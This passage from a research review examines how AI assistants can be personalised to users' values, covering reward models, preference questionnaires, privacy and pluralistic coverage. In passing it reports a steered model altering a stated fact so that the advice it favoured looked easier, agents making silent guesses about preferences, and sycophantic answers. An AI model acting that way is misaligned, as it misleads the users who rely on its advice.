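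In a harder test, the model had to infer a person's answers on one subject after the narrative on that subject was removed. Accuracy fell to 57.4% with demographics and 54.8% without them. Wang and colleagues write that removing demographics affected generalisation in all 12 countries, but accuracy rose in Kenya, from 49.3% to 51.2%. It fell in the other 11, so the small benefit of demographics is probably real. Demographics help most when the model has no direct evidence about the subject, but that is also when it has the least information to correct a mistaken stereotype.

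The breakdown by subject looks too unreliable to show how much demographics helped with religious values. In Kenya, removing demographics apparently cut accuracy on religion by 28 points and raised accuracy on science by 27, which suggests that two columns may have been swapped.

The 57.4% figure may overstate how well the model distinguished between individuals. It did best on subjects where people within a country mostly agreed, so some of its correct answers were probably just the common answers there. The study never tested demographics alone, so it shows what they add to a value profile but not which of the two predicts better. In the woman's case, knowing a good deal about her values on other subjects would still be a poor substitute for knowing her view on this one.

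#### Working backwards from values to demographics

Wang and colleagues then reversed the test by removing the demographic narrative and having the model infer 11 demographic items, including country, gender, age, income and religion, from the value narratives. Average accuracy ranged from 39.5% in Kenya to 59.2% in Britain. Country was the easiest item to infer, and the model identified it correctly for 100% of Germans. It correctly inferred the education level of only 7.5% of Indians and the age group of only 10% of Kenyans.

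They conclude that values alone reveal little about demographics. The averages can't establish that, because they combine easy attributes with hard ones and are reported without a majority-class baseline. A model that always gave the most common answer might do nearly as well on some attributes and much worse on others. The averages also combine attributes that matter very differently to the person, and a model that fails to infer someone's age group might still infer her religion.

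### Whether personalised models beat a shared one

A developer also needs to know whether a model fitted to individuals works better than one model for everybody. Gârbacea argues that disagreement between users is a signal that developers should learn from. But Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, calls the evidence mixed and writes that models without personalisation often match or beat personalised ones. Kang refers to "other studies" for this but cites only one.

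*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models, which score answers, on how often they picked the answer a user had preferred. On the PRISM dataset, a shared model was right 77.9% of the time, while seven personalised methods scored between 52.8% and 74.3%.

Those figures come from one test comparison per user, and there were only 139 users. On the full set of test comparisons, which appears in an appendix, the shared model still scored higher than the best personalised method, but by less than two points (64.5% to 62.7%). Each new user had expressed about 15 preferences, which may be too few to learn someone's tastes from.

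On a second dataset, in which people chose between summaries of Reddit posts, a personalisation method called LoRE picked the preferred summary 82.6% of the time, compared with 73.7% for the shared model. So "often match or exceed" fairly describes Rezk and colleagues' results, but those results don't show that personalisation fails in general.

#### Putting past examples in the prompt

Picking the better of two answers is also different from writing a good one. Rezk and colleagues had models write titles for researchers' abstracts and measured how many words these titles shared with the researchers' own. The simplest form of personalisation, putting a few of the researcher's past examples in the prompt, worked best for models with at least 3 billion parameters. In smaller models, a good reward model helped more. The largest model's overlap score was 48.9 with the examples, 45.5 with no personalisation,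 and about 46 with the best reward models, shared or personalised.

This supports personalisation based on past choices, which requires no demographic facts. However, the researchers didn't test examples from other people, so part of the gain may come from seeing what academic titles look like.

They also show that some earlier claims of success are doubtful, because developers sometimes used the same reward model to guide a model's writing and to grade it. Graded this way, one personalised method beat unpersonalised writing 96% of the time, even though its titles had less in common with the researchers' own than the unpersonalised titles did.

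#### When personalisation has room to help

A personalised model can beat a shared one only if people disagree and each person is fairly consistent. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets and found that the gains followed this pattern. Personalisation helped greatly on an artificial dataset built from opposing preferences. It helped little on Reddit summaries judged by five human raters, because a majority vote already matched each rater's choices 81–87% of the time.

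This seems to conflict with LoRE's success on Reddit summaries, but the two studies used different raters and methods. Results also differ for past examples in the prompt, which left predictions near chance in the study by Dong and colleagues. Dong's team used Llama 2, from 2023, while Rezk's team used the newer Qwen 2.5. By 2026 both models were far behind the best ones, which may learn better from examples.

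Averages can hide the users for whom personalisation matters most. In the third dataset, one of eight simulated users agreed with the majority only 33% of the time, and the shared model failed that user. Giving each user a separate reward model fixed this. But on the two artificial datasets, fitting a reward model to individuals made it up to 20% worse at judging safety and reasoning.

Kang models each user's score for an answer as a weighted sum of features that all users share, where only the weights differ from person to person. The paper proves that a system can efficiently learn both the features and the weights from people's choices if, and only if, users' weights vary enough to expose every feature that could change which answer is best. If every rater weighed career and family in the same proportion, the system couldn't use their choices to separate the two, and it couldn't reliably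 pick the best answer for someone who weighed them differently.

The proof makes strong assumptions, including that every user has a clear best answer, and Kang tested the result only on simulated data. The proof doesn't use demographics. The system needs data showing which choices came from the same person, but not who that person is. Diverse raters still matter, because a training set without devout people might never expose the system to a feature that matters to them.

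Much of the disagreement that personalisation could address has little to do with identity or deep values. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that judged accuracy had the largest effect on which answers people chose. When accuracy was equal, people differed most over links, emoji and tables. An estimated 46% of users disliked emoji, and an assistant can offer an emoji setting without knowing anything else about the user.

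### A value profile can be a guess, and a sensitive one

A model that infers a user's values instead of their demographics is still guessing. Suppose an assistant reads a year of a woman's emails to her father's doctor and writes "puts family duty before career" in her profile. She may instead be the only relative nearby and resent having to help. Sorensen and colleagues describe value profiles as "inherently, guesses", and warn that several sets of values could explain the same ratings, so the model may pick one arbitrarily. They suggest that people could correct their profiles or write their own.

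They also argue that it may be fairer to represent people by values they endorse than by groups they never chose to join. That is a good reason to prefer a profile the woman has written or approved, but not one she has never seen, because she hasn't endorsed anything in it.

Values can also be as private as demographics. The narratives in *ExpertIVS* include a person's religious identity, how often they pray, which party they would vote for and their position on the left-right political scale. Removing the demographic narrative left all of this information in place. European law treats it as special-category data, and calling it "values" does not free a company from the legal restrictions.

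A profile tends to reveal someone's group when it describes views that the group predicts well. In the toxicity data, a person's tolerance for swearing revealed almost nothing about her background. Profiles built from political answers, however, separated conservatives from liberals. "Wants to see her father every week" reveals much less about the woman than "believes that God requires children to care for their parents", and it may be just as useful for the decision about the job.

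## Asking users for their values and using the answers

The simplest way to get a description of the woman's values that she endorses is to ask her, and people generally seem to prefer being asked. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 530 of the people whose chatbot conversations make up PRISM about six ways of personalising an assistant. Methods that rely on what users deliberately state or rate averaged 74 out of 100 for acceptability, compared with 53 for methods that infer things from sources such as demographics or chat history.

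### Four ways to ask

| Method | Effort | What it reveals | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-text instructions | A few sentences, once | Whatever the user thinks to mention | Too vague, or silent on the question at hand |
| Questionnaire | Ten minutes or more, once | Priorities across many values | People give up, and broad values may not settle a particular decision |
| Choice between sample answers | Several comparisons per request | Tastes that are hard to put into words | People reward length and flattery |
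| Clarifying question | Seconds, when the need arises | The preference that this answer depends on | It interrupts, and people check the answer less |

Most large assistants have a box for free-text instructions. *Offscript* (2025) cites an analysis of instructions shared on Reddit, which found ten recurring difficulties in telling a model how to find and present information. Vagueness is an obvious one, since "be sensitive to my family situation" gives an assistant little to act on. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) raises the question of whether a description is specific enough to use, and notes that people revise their criteria once they see what a system produces. A settings page could therefore show a sample answer beside the box.

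Questionnaires cover more topics but take longer. The one in *Tailored to you* (2026), which a model used to write a short persona for some participants, took a median of 26 minutes. The researchers paid participants $20 an hour, and unpaid users would probably give up sooner. Writing freely can be less of a burden. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) compared ways of telling an assistive robot how to behave. With one participant excluded, people reported less effort and frustration when they described what they wanted than when they filled in a questionnaire.

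Asking users to choose between samples works well for preferences they can't easily describe. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) had 20 people compare pairs of app screens for this reason, and because comparing takes less thought than rating. But people's judgments reflect length and sycophancy as well as substance. In the *PRISM-X* experiment, every extra 100 characters in a model's first answer multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. Among conversations of equal length, people gave higher ratings to the more sycophantic ones.

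Closed questions are quicker to answer than open ones. In *ProCompNav* (2026), a study of systems that look for the object a person has in mind, 20 people took a median of 2.7 seconds to answer each yes/no question and 9.3 seconds to answer each open one, and all 20 preferred yes/no. For questions about values, the wording matters more than the format. Nearly everyone would say yes to "Is family important to you?" A more useful question makes clear what the person would give up with each option: "Would you rather take the better job and see your father once a month, or stay and see him every week?" This also asks about the decision itself, so the woman can answer without mentioning her religion.

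Fewer than half of the regular users of AI research tools surveyed for *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) wanted to steer the tools by answering follow-up questions. Models also don't always ask when they should. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a phone, describes "silent guesses", in which an agent notices that it doesn't know the user's preference and makes one up. One open model, Qwen3.8-27B, often considered asking and then decided against it.

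### Answering questions makes people less careful

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as which smart lock to buy and how to get it installed. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions before making a recommendation. Everyone saw one sound recommendation and two that each broke a stated requirement, for instance a two-week installation when the instructions said one week.

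People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied than those in the other group. They also spent less time reviewing each recommendation (55 seconds versus 81) and accepted more of them unchanged (60% versus 46%), including more of the flawed ones (52% versus 39%).

Some of this is the intended effect of asking questions. The assistant matched its recommendations to the preferences people had just stated and picked at random for everyone else, who had more reason to ask for changes. Comparing results within the group that answered questions avoids most of this problem. These people accepted a recommendation that broke a requirement 60% of the time when the questions had covered that part of the decision, and 43% of the time when the questions had skipped it. They were also less likely to point out the error when the questions had covered that part (23% against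 37%).

So if the assistant asks the woman how often she wants to see her father, she may be less likely to notice that the flights it suggests cost more than she said she could spend. A builder can reduce this risk by having the assistant list her stated limits next to its answer and check the answer against each one.

### UserAlign: finding an answer by comparison

Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, turned the choice between sample answers into an algorithm, UserAlign. It leaves the model unchanged. The model writes many answers to one request, and the algorithm looks for the user's favourite by showing her two at a time:

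1. The model writes a pool of, say, 20 answers. Half are ordinary answers. For the other half, it first lists interests that different people might have and then writes an answer for each.
2. The system converts each answer y into a list of numbers φ(y). It assumes that the user's taste is a list of weights θ, and that she prefers answers with a higher score θ·φ(y).
3. It shows her the answer that its best estimate of θ puts first, beside the challenger that could beat it by the widest margin under any θ it hasn't ruled out.
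4. She picks one, and the system rules out every θ that would have predicted the opposite choice.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until no remaining θ puts a challenger ahead by more than a set margin, and then returns the leader.

Suppose dishes have only two scores, for spiciness and plant content, each from −1 to 1. If someone picks a mild vegetable risotto (−0.8, 0.9) over chicken fajitas (0.6, −0.7), the system rules out every taste for which −1.4θ₁ + 1.6θ₂ is negative, which is half of all possible tastes.

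Step 4 makes the method fast. The usual theory allows for people who sometimes pick the answer they like less. With that allowance, the algorithm used about 180 comparisons on dinner suggestions before stopping, and its choice beat the model's default answer 83% of the time. At the same setting, UserAlign stopped after about two comparisons, and its choice beat the default 85% of the time. The drawback is that one careless click can permanently rule out the user's real taste.

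Pădurean and colleagues first tested the method on users that GPT-4o-mini simulated from short descriptions. The table shows how often the chosen answer beat the default one, with the average number of comparisons in brackets.

| Task | No comparisons | One | Around ten | Until it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner suggestions | 54% | 75% | 100% (11.4) | 99% (19.1) |
| Travel suggestions | 59% | 74% | 95% (11.6) | 100% (20.7) |
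| Questions in specialist fields | 52% | 65% | 91% (11.5) | 96% (21.1) |
| Images | 41% | 58% | 65% (7.6) | 95% (49.3) |

The last column is less impressive than it looks, because a user with consistent tastes can find her favourite among 20 answers in 19 comparisons with a plain knockout, in which the winner of each pair is compared with the next answer. For the 40 images, a knockout takes 39 comparisons, ten fewer than UserAlign needed. UserAlign is useful because it can stop early with a good answer, or search pools far too large for a knockout. With 1,000 dinner suggestions, it won 87% of the time after five comparisons and 97% after twenty.

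They then recruited 960 people online. When people chose dinner suggestions for themselves, UserAlign's pick beat the default 79% of the time after five comparisons and 86% after ten. For images, it won 80% of the time after ten and 82% after twenty. Choosing the pairs at random worked nearly as well (73% and 77% for dinner, 78% and 79% for images), and with about 120 sessions per figure, any of these differences between the two methods could be due to chance. UserAlign had a clearer lead when people role-played a character described to them, probably because that made their choices more consistent. In practice, a handful of comparisons helps a lot, however the system picks the pairs.

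UserAlign uses no demographic facts and starts over with each request, so it has nothing to store. But the user has to make a new set of comparisons each time. Ten comparisons of one-line dinner ideas are tolerable, but the woman would have to read around a dozen long answers about her job and her father. She could compare one-sentence summaries instead, though her choices would be a less reliable sign of which full answer would help her.

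### From a questionnaire to advice

The woman could instead fill in a questionnaire once, and the assistant could work out which of her answers matter for each request. Poole and Jahanbakhsh built such a system based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's circle of 19 basic values. Neighbouring values, such as caring and dependability, tend to go together, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict.

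The questionnaire has 57 items, three per value. Each describes a person, and the user rates from 1 to 6 how similar that person is to her. For each value, the system averages her ratings and subtracts her overall average to get a priority u, which is positive if she rates the value above her own average.

When a request comes in, a language model gives each value a relevance r of 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies the two,

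s = u × r,

and picks the two values with the highest products. It also picks up to two relevant values with negative priorities, which it tells the model to play down. If every relevance score is 0, as for a factual question, it leaves the answer alone.

Suppose the woman's job question produces these figures:

| Value | Priority (u) | Relevance (r) | Product (s) | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
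| Security | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 | Emphasises it |
| Self-direction | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Emphasises it |
| Achievement | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | Leaves it out |
| Tradition | −0.4 | 1 | −0.40 | Plays it down |

Self-direction scores higher than achievement because she cares about it more, even though it is only half as relevant. An assistant that had guessed her religion from the Friday prayers might well have emphasised tradition, the only value here that she rates below her average.

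The method loses information. If a user's average rating is 4.4 and she rates tradition 4 out of 6, her priority for tradition is −0.4, but that rating hardly means she wants the assistant to disregard tradition. The system also tells the model that she "STRONGLY" values her top two priorities, even if they rank only slightly above the others. Yet when Poole and Jahanbakhsh describe a full profile in words, they label a priority of 0.8 as only moderate.

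#### Three ways to steer the model

The simplest method, called targeted prompting, puts the selected values and their definitions in the model's instructions, along with the values to play down.

Activation steering changes the model's internal state instead. For each value, the researchers find the difference between the model's activations on answers that express the value and on answers that don't, then add that difference to the activations while the model writes. Adding more than two values at once made the answers less coherent, which is one reason the system selects only two.

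The remaining method is to train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each value. Each adapter learns from pairs of answers to the same dilemma to favour the one that expresses the value. Activation steering and adapters each worked better when combined with the targeted prompt.

#### What the steering achieved

In the main test, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, advised 152 people on invented dilemmas. Their profiles came from a survey of 959 Americans. GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each answer expressed each value, from 1 to 6. The rank correlation between these ratings and the person's own priorities is 1 if both put the relevant values in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. GPT-4o separately scored the logic of each answer from 1 to 5.

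| What the model received | Rank correlation | Logic score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| All 19 priorities | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Targeted prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Targeted prompt and activation steering | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| Targeted prompt and adapters | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Demographic facts made no difference, and the same was true of two other models, Qwen3-8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. But the comparison was a little unfair because the prompt with demographic facts asked the model to tailor its framing "when relevant", while the prompts with values told it to make its advice consistent with those values.

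Poole and Jahanbakhsh conclude that a model does better with a few relevant values than with a full profile. One of their checks suggests that the gain came from telling the model which values to play down, and that naming the two top values added little by itself. When they removed the instruction about which values to play down, the targeted prompt's correlation fell from 0.363 to 0.295, almost exactly the full profile's score. (The check used a smaller sample, which is why the starting figure is 0.363 instead of 0.372.)

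Their printed example resembles the woman's case. A photographer can take a funded six-month residency, but three elderly neighbours and a sister with newborn twins rely on the photographer's help. The photographer's questionnaire answers put achievement, self-direction and resources first. Given only demographics, the model advised staying. With the targeted prompt, it advised going, but it also wrote that "there are arrangements in place" for the people left behind. The photographer had said that finding cover would be a scramble and that some real harm could result. The model's answer changed a fact in a way that made the preferred choice look easier, which is a worse fault than fitting someone's values poorly.

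The instructions may have encouraged this, because they required the model to take a clear side in two to four sentences. A builder could use the same two values to decide which considerations to present first, while still giving the user all of them.

#### What human readers noticed

In one check, 52 people rated the logic of 299 answers. On average, they gave the untailored answers 4.10, those from the targeted prompt 4.04, and those from the prompt with adapters 3.88. The AI judge had marked the last group down much more heavily. Agreement was higher between the judge and the raters (0.21, where 1 is perfect) than among the raters themselves (0.10), but both were low.

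In the other check, 51 people rated how strongly answers expressed particular values. The targeted prompt raised their ratings of the intended values from 4.44 to 4.62 out of 6. This small change suggests that a user might hardly notice the tailoring. Nobody ran this check on the adapters, which had produced the highest correlation.

People weren't asked in either check whether they wanted the tailored advice or found it more helpful. *PRISM-X* gives some reason to doubt that they did. When participants compared four models without knowing which was which, they picked the one with a personal profile in its prompt 18% of the time and the generic model 22% of the time. The model with the profile gave shorter answers, which explains much of the gap. The kind of profile also seems to have mattered. People rated their conversations 52 out of 100 when the profile contained only demographics, and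 59 when it also summarised their stated preferences and past choices. The generic model also scored about 59, so even the fuller profile was no improvement over having none. These were small Llama models, and a stronger one might make better use of the same information.

#### Whom the method served worst

With the best method, the correlation was lowest for people who put power over others first (0.41), almost as low for those who put personal security first (0.42), and highest for those who put the natural world first (0.61). The woman in the worked example might put personal security first.

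Poole and Jahanbakhsh describe values like power as the hardest to steer towards, and suspect that training has made models caring and cautious by default. But steering did work for users who value power, raising their correlation by 0.45 from −0.04, compared with a rise of 0.37 from 0.24 for users who value nature. Users who value power still came last, mainly because the untailored model had served them so badly.

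### Objections to relying on what people say

Perhaps few people will bother to state their values, especially on a settings page, which requires them to predict what they will want. Many ChatGPT users don't know that the assistant has a memory. In an experiment described in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025), people solving problems could switch to a different plan at any time but often didn't. Still, someone who never opens the settings may answer one question about her father while asking for advice about him.

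Stated values may also change. Kirk and colleagues showed participants what they had written two years earlier about how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This probably overstates how stable people's preferences are, because only about a third of the original participants took part in the follow-up, and people tend to agree with their own words. The statements were also about chatbots, so they are weak evidence about whether someone's view of family duty will change after a parent's stroke. When circumstances change that much, the assistant should ask again.

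The most serious objection to relying on declared values is that it unfairly leaves the explaining to people whom the defaults don't suit. The burden is greater if they have to repeat themselves. *Say It My Way* (2026) studied blind people using an app that describes images. The app kept no preferences between sessions, so anyone who wanted a different style of description had to ask for it again each session.

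If the assistant stores a preference with the user's permission, the user has to state it only once. The assistant can also ask the same question of everyone who brings up moving away from a parent, including people who would have been happy with the default answer. This shares the work more fairly, but people whose values the question doesn't cover still have extra work to do.

### Scope, expiry and editing

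Researchers have studied how to collect preferences more than when those preferences should stop applying. Suppose a woman tells her assistant, "Being near my father matters more to me than a promotion." The assistant could store her exact words with the date, a note that she said this herself, and the kind of decision she was talking about (jobs and moves).

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) instructs the model, "Do not assume preferences that were not discussed." Where the user has said nothing, the model uses neutral defaults. Under that rule, the assistant wouldn't assume from the woman's statement about her father that she wants traditional advice about marriage. A general value profile gives less protection against such assumptions, because Schwartz's values are meant to apply to every part of life, and a model decides which ones are relevant.

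A fixed expiry date for a preference is easy to build but often wrong. The woman's preference could last ten years, or it could end next week if her father dies, and it would be cruel to keep bringing it up then. A better design ties the preference to the facts behind it and asks again when they change, with an expiry date as a fallback. Anything she says in the current conversation should override what she said before.

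In *PRISM-X*, 47% of people edited their old preference statement when they saw it, even though nearly all of them still agreed with it. The edits were small, averaging about 120 characters. An assistant could quote the woman's statement to her at a suitable moment and ask whether it still holds. If she deletes it, the company also has to delete any summary or profile that a model wrote from it, or the preference will continue to affect the answers she gets.

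### Protecting declared values

A value that a user states can be as sensitive as one that a company infers, and it is more reliable evidence because it comes from the user. Two technical methods are meant to let companies learn from such data without exposing the users who provided it.

Differential privacy limits how much a model can reveal about any single answer in its training data. Changing that answer can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, where ε is the "privacy budget". This factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1, which is strong protection, but nearly nine million at ε = 16, which is almost no protection.

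Randomised response is one way to do this. For a question with K options, the system keeps the true answer with probability e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1) and otherwise replaces it with one of the others at random. With four options and ε = 1, it keeps 48% of the true answers.

Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, applied this to the World Values Survey. They first showed that protection is necessary, because an attacker with access to a model trained on average answers from different regions could often tell which region a set of answers came from. With randomised response, their best model was as accurate as one trained without protection, at ε = 16. If every question had four options, the chance that the method changed even one of the 1,500 training answers at that setting was about 1 in 2,000. Accuracy did not fall because the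 method gave the answers almost no protection.

A second test, on opinions from different countries, gives a better idea of how much privacy protection reduces the benefit of training. Training without protection raised the model's similarity to people's real answers from 0.69 to 0.84, while training at ε = 1 raised it to 0.75, about 40% of the gain. The privacy budget also grows with each question a person answers. At ε = 1 per item, someone who completed the 57-item questionnaire would have a total budget of 57, which guarantees very little privacy.

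This kind of noise can help a company learn what people in general want, but it can't help an assistant serve one person. If the assistant scrambled the woman's own answers at ε = 1, more than half of them would be wrong.

Federated learning keeps the raw data on users' devices. In *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026), each device trains a small model on its owner's choices. It then sends the server the updated weights and 64 numbers that summarise the owner's preferences. The server passes these summaries to other devices, which learn most from those that resemble their own.

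With 100 simulated devices and the open model Gemma 2B, the resulting answers beat an untrained model's 60% of the time on helpfulness and 92% on harmlessness. The figures for a federated method that trained one model for everybody were 41% and 75%. Half the devices held choices that favoured helpful answers and the other half held choices that favoured harmless ones, so the test covered only that disagreement and none about religion or family.

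The summaries are also a privacy problem. The method pushes the two groups' summaries apart, and the server sorts the devices into groups. If a company used the method to learn about religious views, it could find out which group the woman belonged to without seeing any of her choices.

For one person's declared preferences, sending the company less data may help more. If the woman's phone stored her questionnaire answers and selected the values relevant to each request, the company would receive two or three of her priorities with the job question and none with a request for a recipe.

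## Answering well with no information about the user

An assistant can also help the woman with the job offer without being told her priorities. It may have to, because she could be a new user with memory turned off. Suppose she writes only this: "I've been offered a much better job 500 miles away. My father is 83 and lives alone near me. Should I take it?" The assistant has at least four ways to answer.

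### One request, four answers

It can set out the range of reasonable views:

> Some people would go, because a chance like this may not come again, and paid care and regular visits can keep a parent safe. Some would stay, because they believe a child owes it to a parent to stay, or because they'd rather have the time with him. Others would try to avoid the choice by asking to work remotely or asking him to move too.

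It can give conditional advice:

> If seeing your father every week matters most to you, I'd turn the job down unless you can do it remotely. If your career matters most, I'd take it and arrange his care before leaving. If security matters most, I'd subtract the cost of care and flights from the raise before deciding.

It can ask one question whose answer would change the advice:

> Would you rather stay within an hour of your father and probably lose this job, or take the job and see him about once a month?

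Or it can give a plain default that is easy to alter:

> I'd ask the employer for two weeks and use them to find out what your father wants and what his care would cost. If he can manage with help, I'd take the job and review it after a year. I've assumed you'd go if he were well looked after. If you'd rather stay near him regardless, I can plan for that instead.

Giving a range or conditional advice is the most private approach, because the user can read the part that fits her without telling the company which part it was. She discloses something if she answers a question or corrects a default answer.

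There is some evidence that covering the possibilities in one reply can work better than asking a clarifying question. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) found that a model that listed several readings of an ambiguous question, with an answer to each, did better than a system that asked what the user meant and then answered. Sometimes the clarifying question was about the wrong thing. Asking also failed because the simulated user didn't give every reply a person plausibly might, which is more a fault in the test than in asking. The study also concerned unclear wording, whereas the woman's request is clear.

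### Measuring whether people feel represented

A model that tries to give the range of views on a question may leave out some that its users hold. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models cover people's views, using 1,208 participants chosen to match the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each participant answered three of 60 questions. Fifteen questions were political, and the rest covered everyday life and values, including "Should children look after parents in their old age?" Participants wrote their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well each of eight models' answers represented it, and voted on statements by other participants.

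The researchers used the votes to sort people into groups with similar views. They counted a view as covered if the people who held it rated the answer at least 4 ("mostly represented") on average. A model's score is the share of views it covered, averaged over the questions.

On gun control, for example, they found six views. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, for a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33. About 66% of participants held one of those two views, so its coverage weighted by each view's popularity was 0.66. The other seven models covered none.

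Adjusted scores over all 60 questions ranged from 0.35 for Gemma 3 to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3, and most of the differences between models could be due to chance. The score rose only to 0.69 when a view counted as covered if any of the eight models covered it. Weighted scores averaged 0.48, below the 0.52 a model would get by satisfying only the largest group on every question.

The unweighted score is less reliable than it looks because some of the "views" were held by only one person. About 60 people answered each question, and the sorting produced as many as 19 groups. On universal basic income, DeepSeek V3 covered one view of six, held by 1.7% of participants, or about one person. The weighted score reduces this problem, and by that measure models still fail to represent many people. Unweighted scores were higher on the everyday questions (0.37 to 0.49) than on the political ones (0.22 to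 0.36), which is mildly encouraging for the woman.

To score newer models without new participants, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict people's ratings on the political questions. Based on these predictions, Grok-4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.19. These scores deserve little weight because, in tests on the original models, Gemini's predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points, only slightly better than the 0.70 from using each person's average rating of the other answers.

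Wu and Bodhwani point out that coverage also needs a second measure, because a model can raise its coverage by listing every view it can think of. They define validity as the share of listed views that people support. Suppose people hold five views on the woman's choice. An answer that lists four views, three of which people hold, has a coverage of 3/5 and a validity of 3/4. An answer that lists twenty views, including all five, has perfect coverage but a validity of only 1/4. The score that Poole-Dayan and colleagues use does not directly penalize the second answer.

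### Training a model to cover more views

An early method, *Modular Pluralism* (2024), had several small models, each trained on a different community's writing, comment on a request, and a larger model summarise their comments. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to train a single model to do both tasks, with a program scoring each answer. An answer could earn up to 1.5 points for matching a reference list of views, 0.3 for not repeating itself and 0.2 for correct formatting. Each view in the answer could match only one view on the list, so rewording the same point earned no extra points.

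| System | Match with the reference views (0–100) | Coverage of survey participants' views (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, told to cover the range | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to cover the range | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| *Modular Pluralism* | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.4, told to cover the range | 39.2 | 0.441 |

The first column favours the trained model, since its training used the same kind of list. A language model wrote the listed views and people then reviewed them, though Fu and colleagues call them human. The second column comes from an adjusted version of the test by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. On that test, GPT-5.4 did slightly better with only an instruction. Training clearly helped the small model, but a builder with a strong model might reasonably start by telling it to cover the range of views.

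### Coverage can fall when users state a view

In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) split real people's comments on a question into separate claims and checked how many of those claims a model's answer covered. Answers covered fewer claims when the model was shown the user's own belief, so an assistant that knows nothing about the woman has an advantage in this respect.

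*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) explains how a model's answers, averaged across users, could match the spread of opinion in a population while each user hears mostly agreement. A model can sometimes leave views out. If the woman has decided to stay and wants help telling the employer, she doesn't need the case for going. But mentioning a belief isn't a request to hear only that view, so a builder should measure coverage both with and without a stated belief.

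### When to ask

Asking is worthwhile if the answer would improve the advice by more than the extra turn costs. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn this into a formula. Let b(θ) be the probability that the user wants θ, and U(θ, a) the value of answer a to someone who wants θ. Without asking, the best the assistant can expect is

V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ) U(θ, a).

A reply y to question q would change the probabilities to b_y, so the question is worth

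VoI(q) = Σ p(y) V(b_y) − V(b),

and the assistant should ask only if this exceeds the cost c of the turn.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Of the people who send the woman's request, 60% want help going and 40% want help staying. Advice is worth 10 to someone it suits and 2 to someone it doesn't. Telling everyone to go is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 on average. If a question settles what the user wants, the advice is worth 10, minus 1 for the extra turn.

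| Situation (illustrative) | Best without asking | After asking | Gain | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant must recommend going or staying | 6.8 | 10 | 3.2 | Yes |
| It can give conditional advice worth 8 to everyone | 8.0 | 10 | 2.0 | Yes |
| 95% of people want the same thing | 9.6 | 10 | 0.4 | No |
| Dinner idea, where a poor fit is still worth 8 | 9.2 | 10 | 0.8 | No |

The result in the second row depends on a good question. If the woman's reply led to the right advice only 80% of the time, the advice after asking would be worth about 8.5 at best. The gain of 0.5 would no longer outweigh the burden of asking, so conditional advice would be better. That burden should also be higher when the question is sensitive, since the user gives up privacy as well as time.

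A stereotype can distort the probabilities. Suppose she had mentioned Friday prayers, and the assistant took this to mean a 90% chance that she wanted to stay. Advising her to stay would then seem to be worth 9.2, asking would seem to gain only 0.8, and the assistant would skip the question. A guess about her religion would have decided the advice without appearing in it. To avoid this, the assistant should base its probabilities on everyone who sends that request.

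#### Letting the user correct the answer instead

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adds another possibility, that the assistant acts first and the user corrects it. In the example, if everyone the default didn't suit used one extra turn to correct it, the default would be worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6. That beats asking, which is worth 10 − 1 = 9, because only 40% of people need the extra turn. If only half of those people corrected it, the default would be worth 8.2. About 79% of them would have to correct it for the default to match asking, and people often stick with whatever plan they are given. The assistant therefore needs to state the assumption behind a default plainly, as it does in the one above.

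#### What happens in tests

Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate the probabilities and simulate the replies to each possible question. They tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Those tasks had a score to maximise, such as 10 points for the right diagnosis. The woman's decision has no such score, so the formula is more useful there for guiding thought than for calculating an answer.

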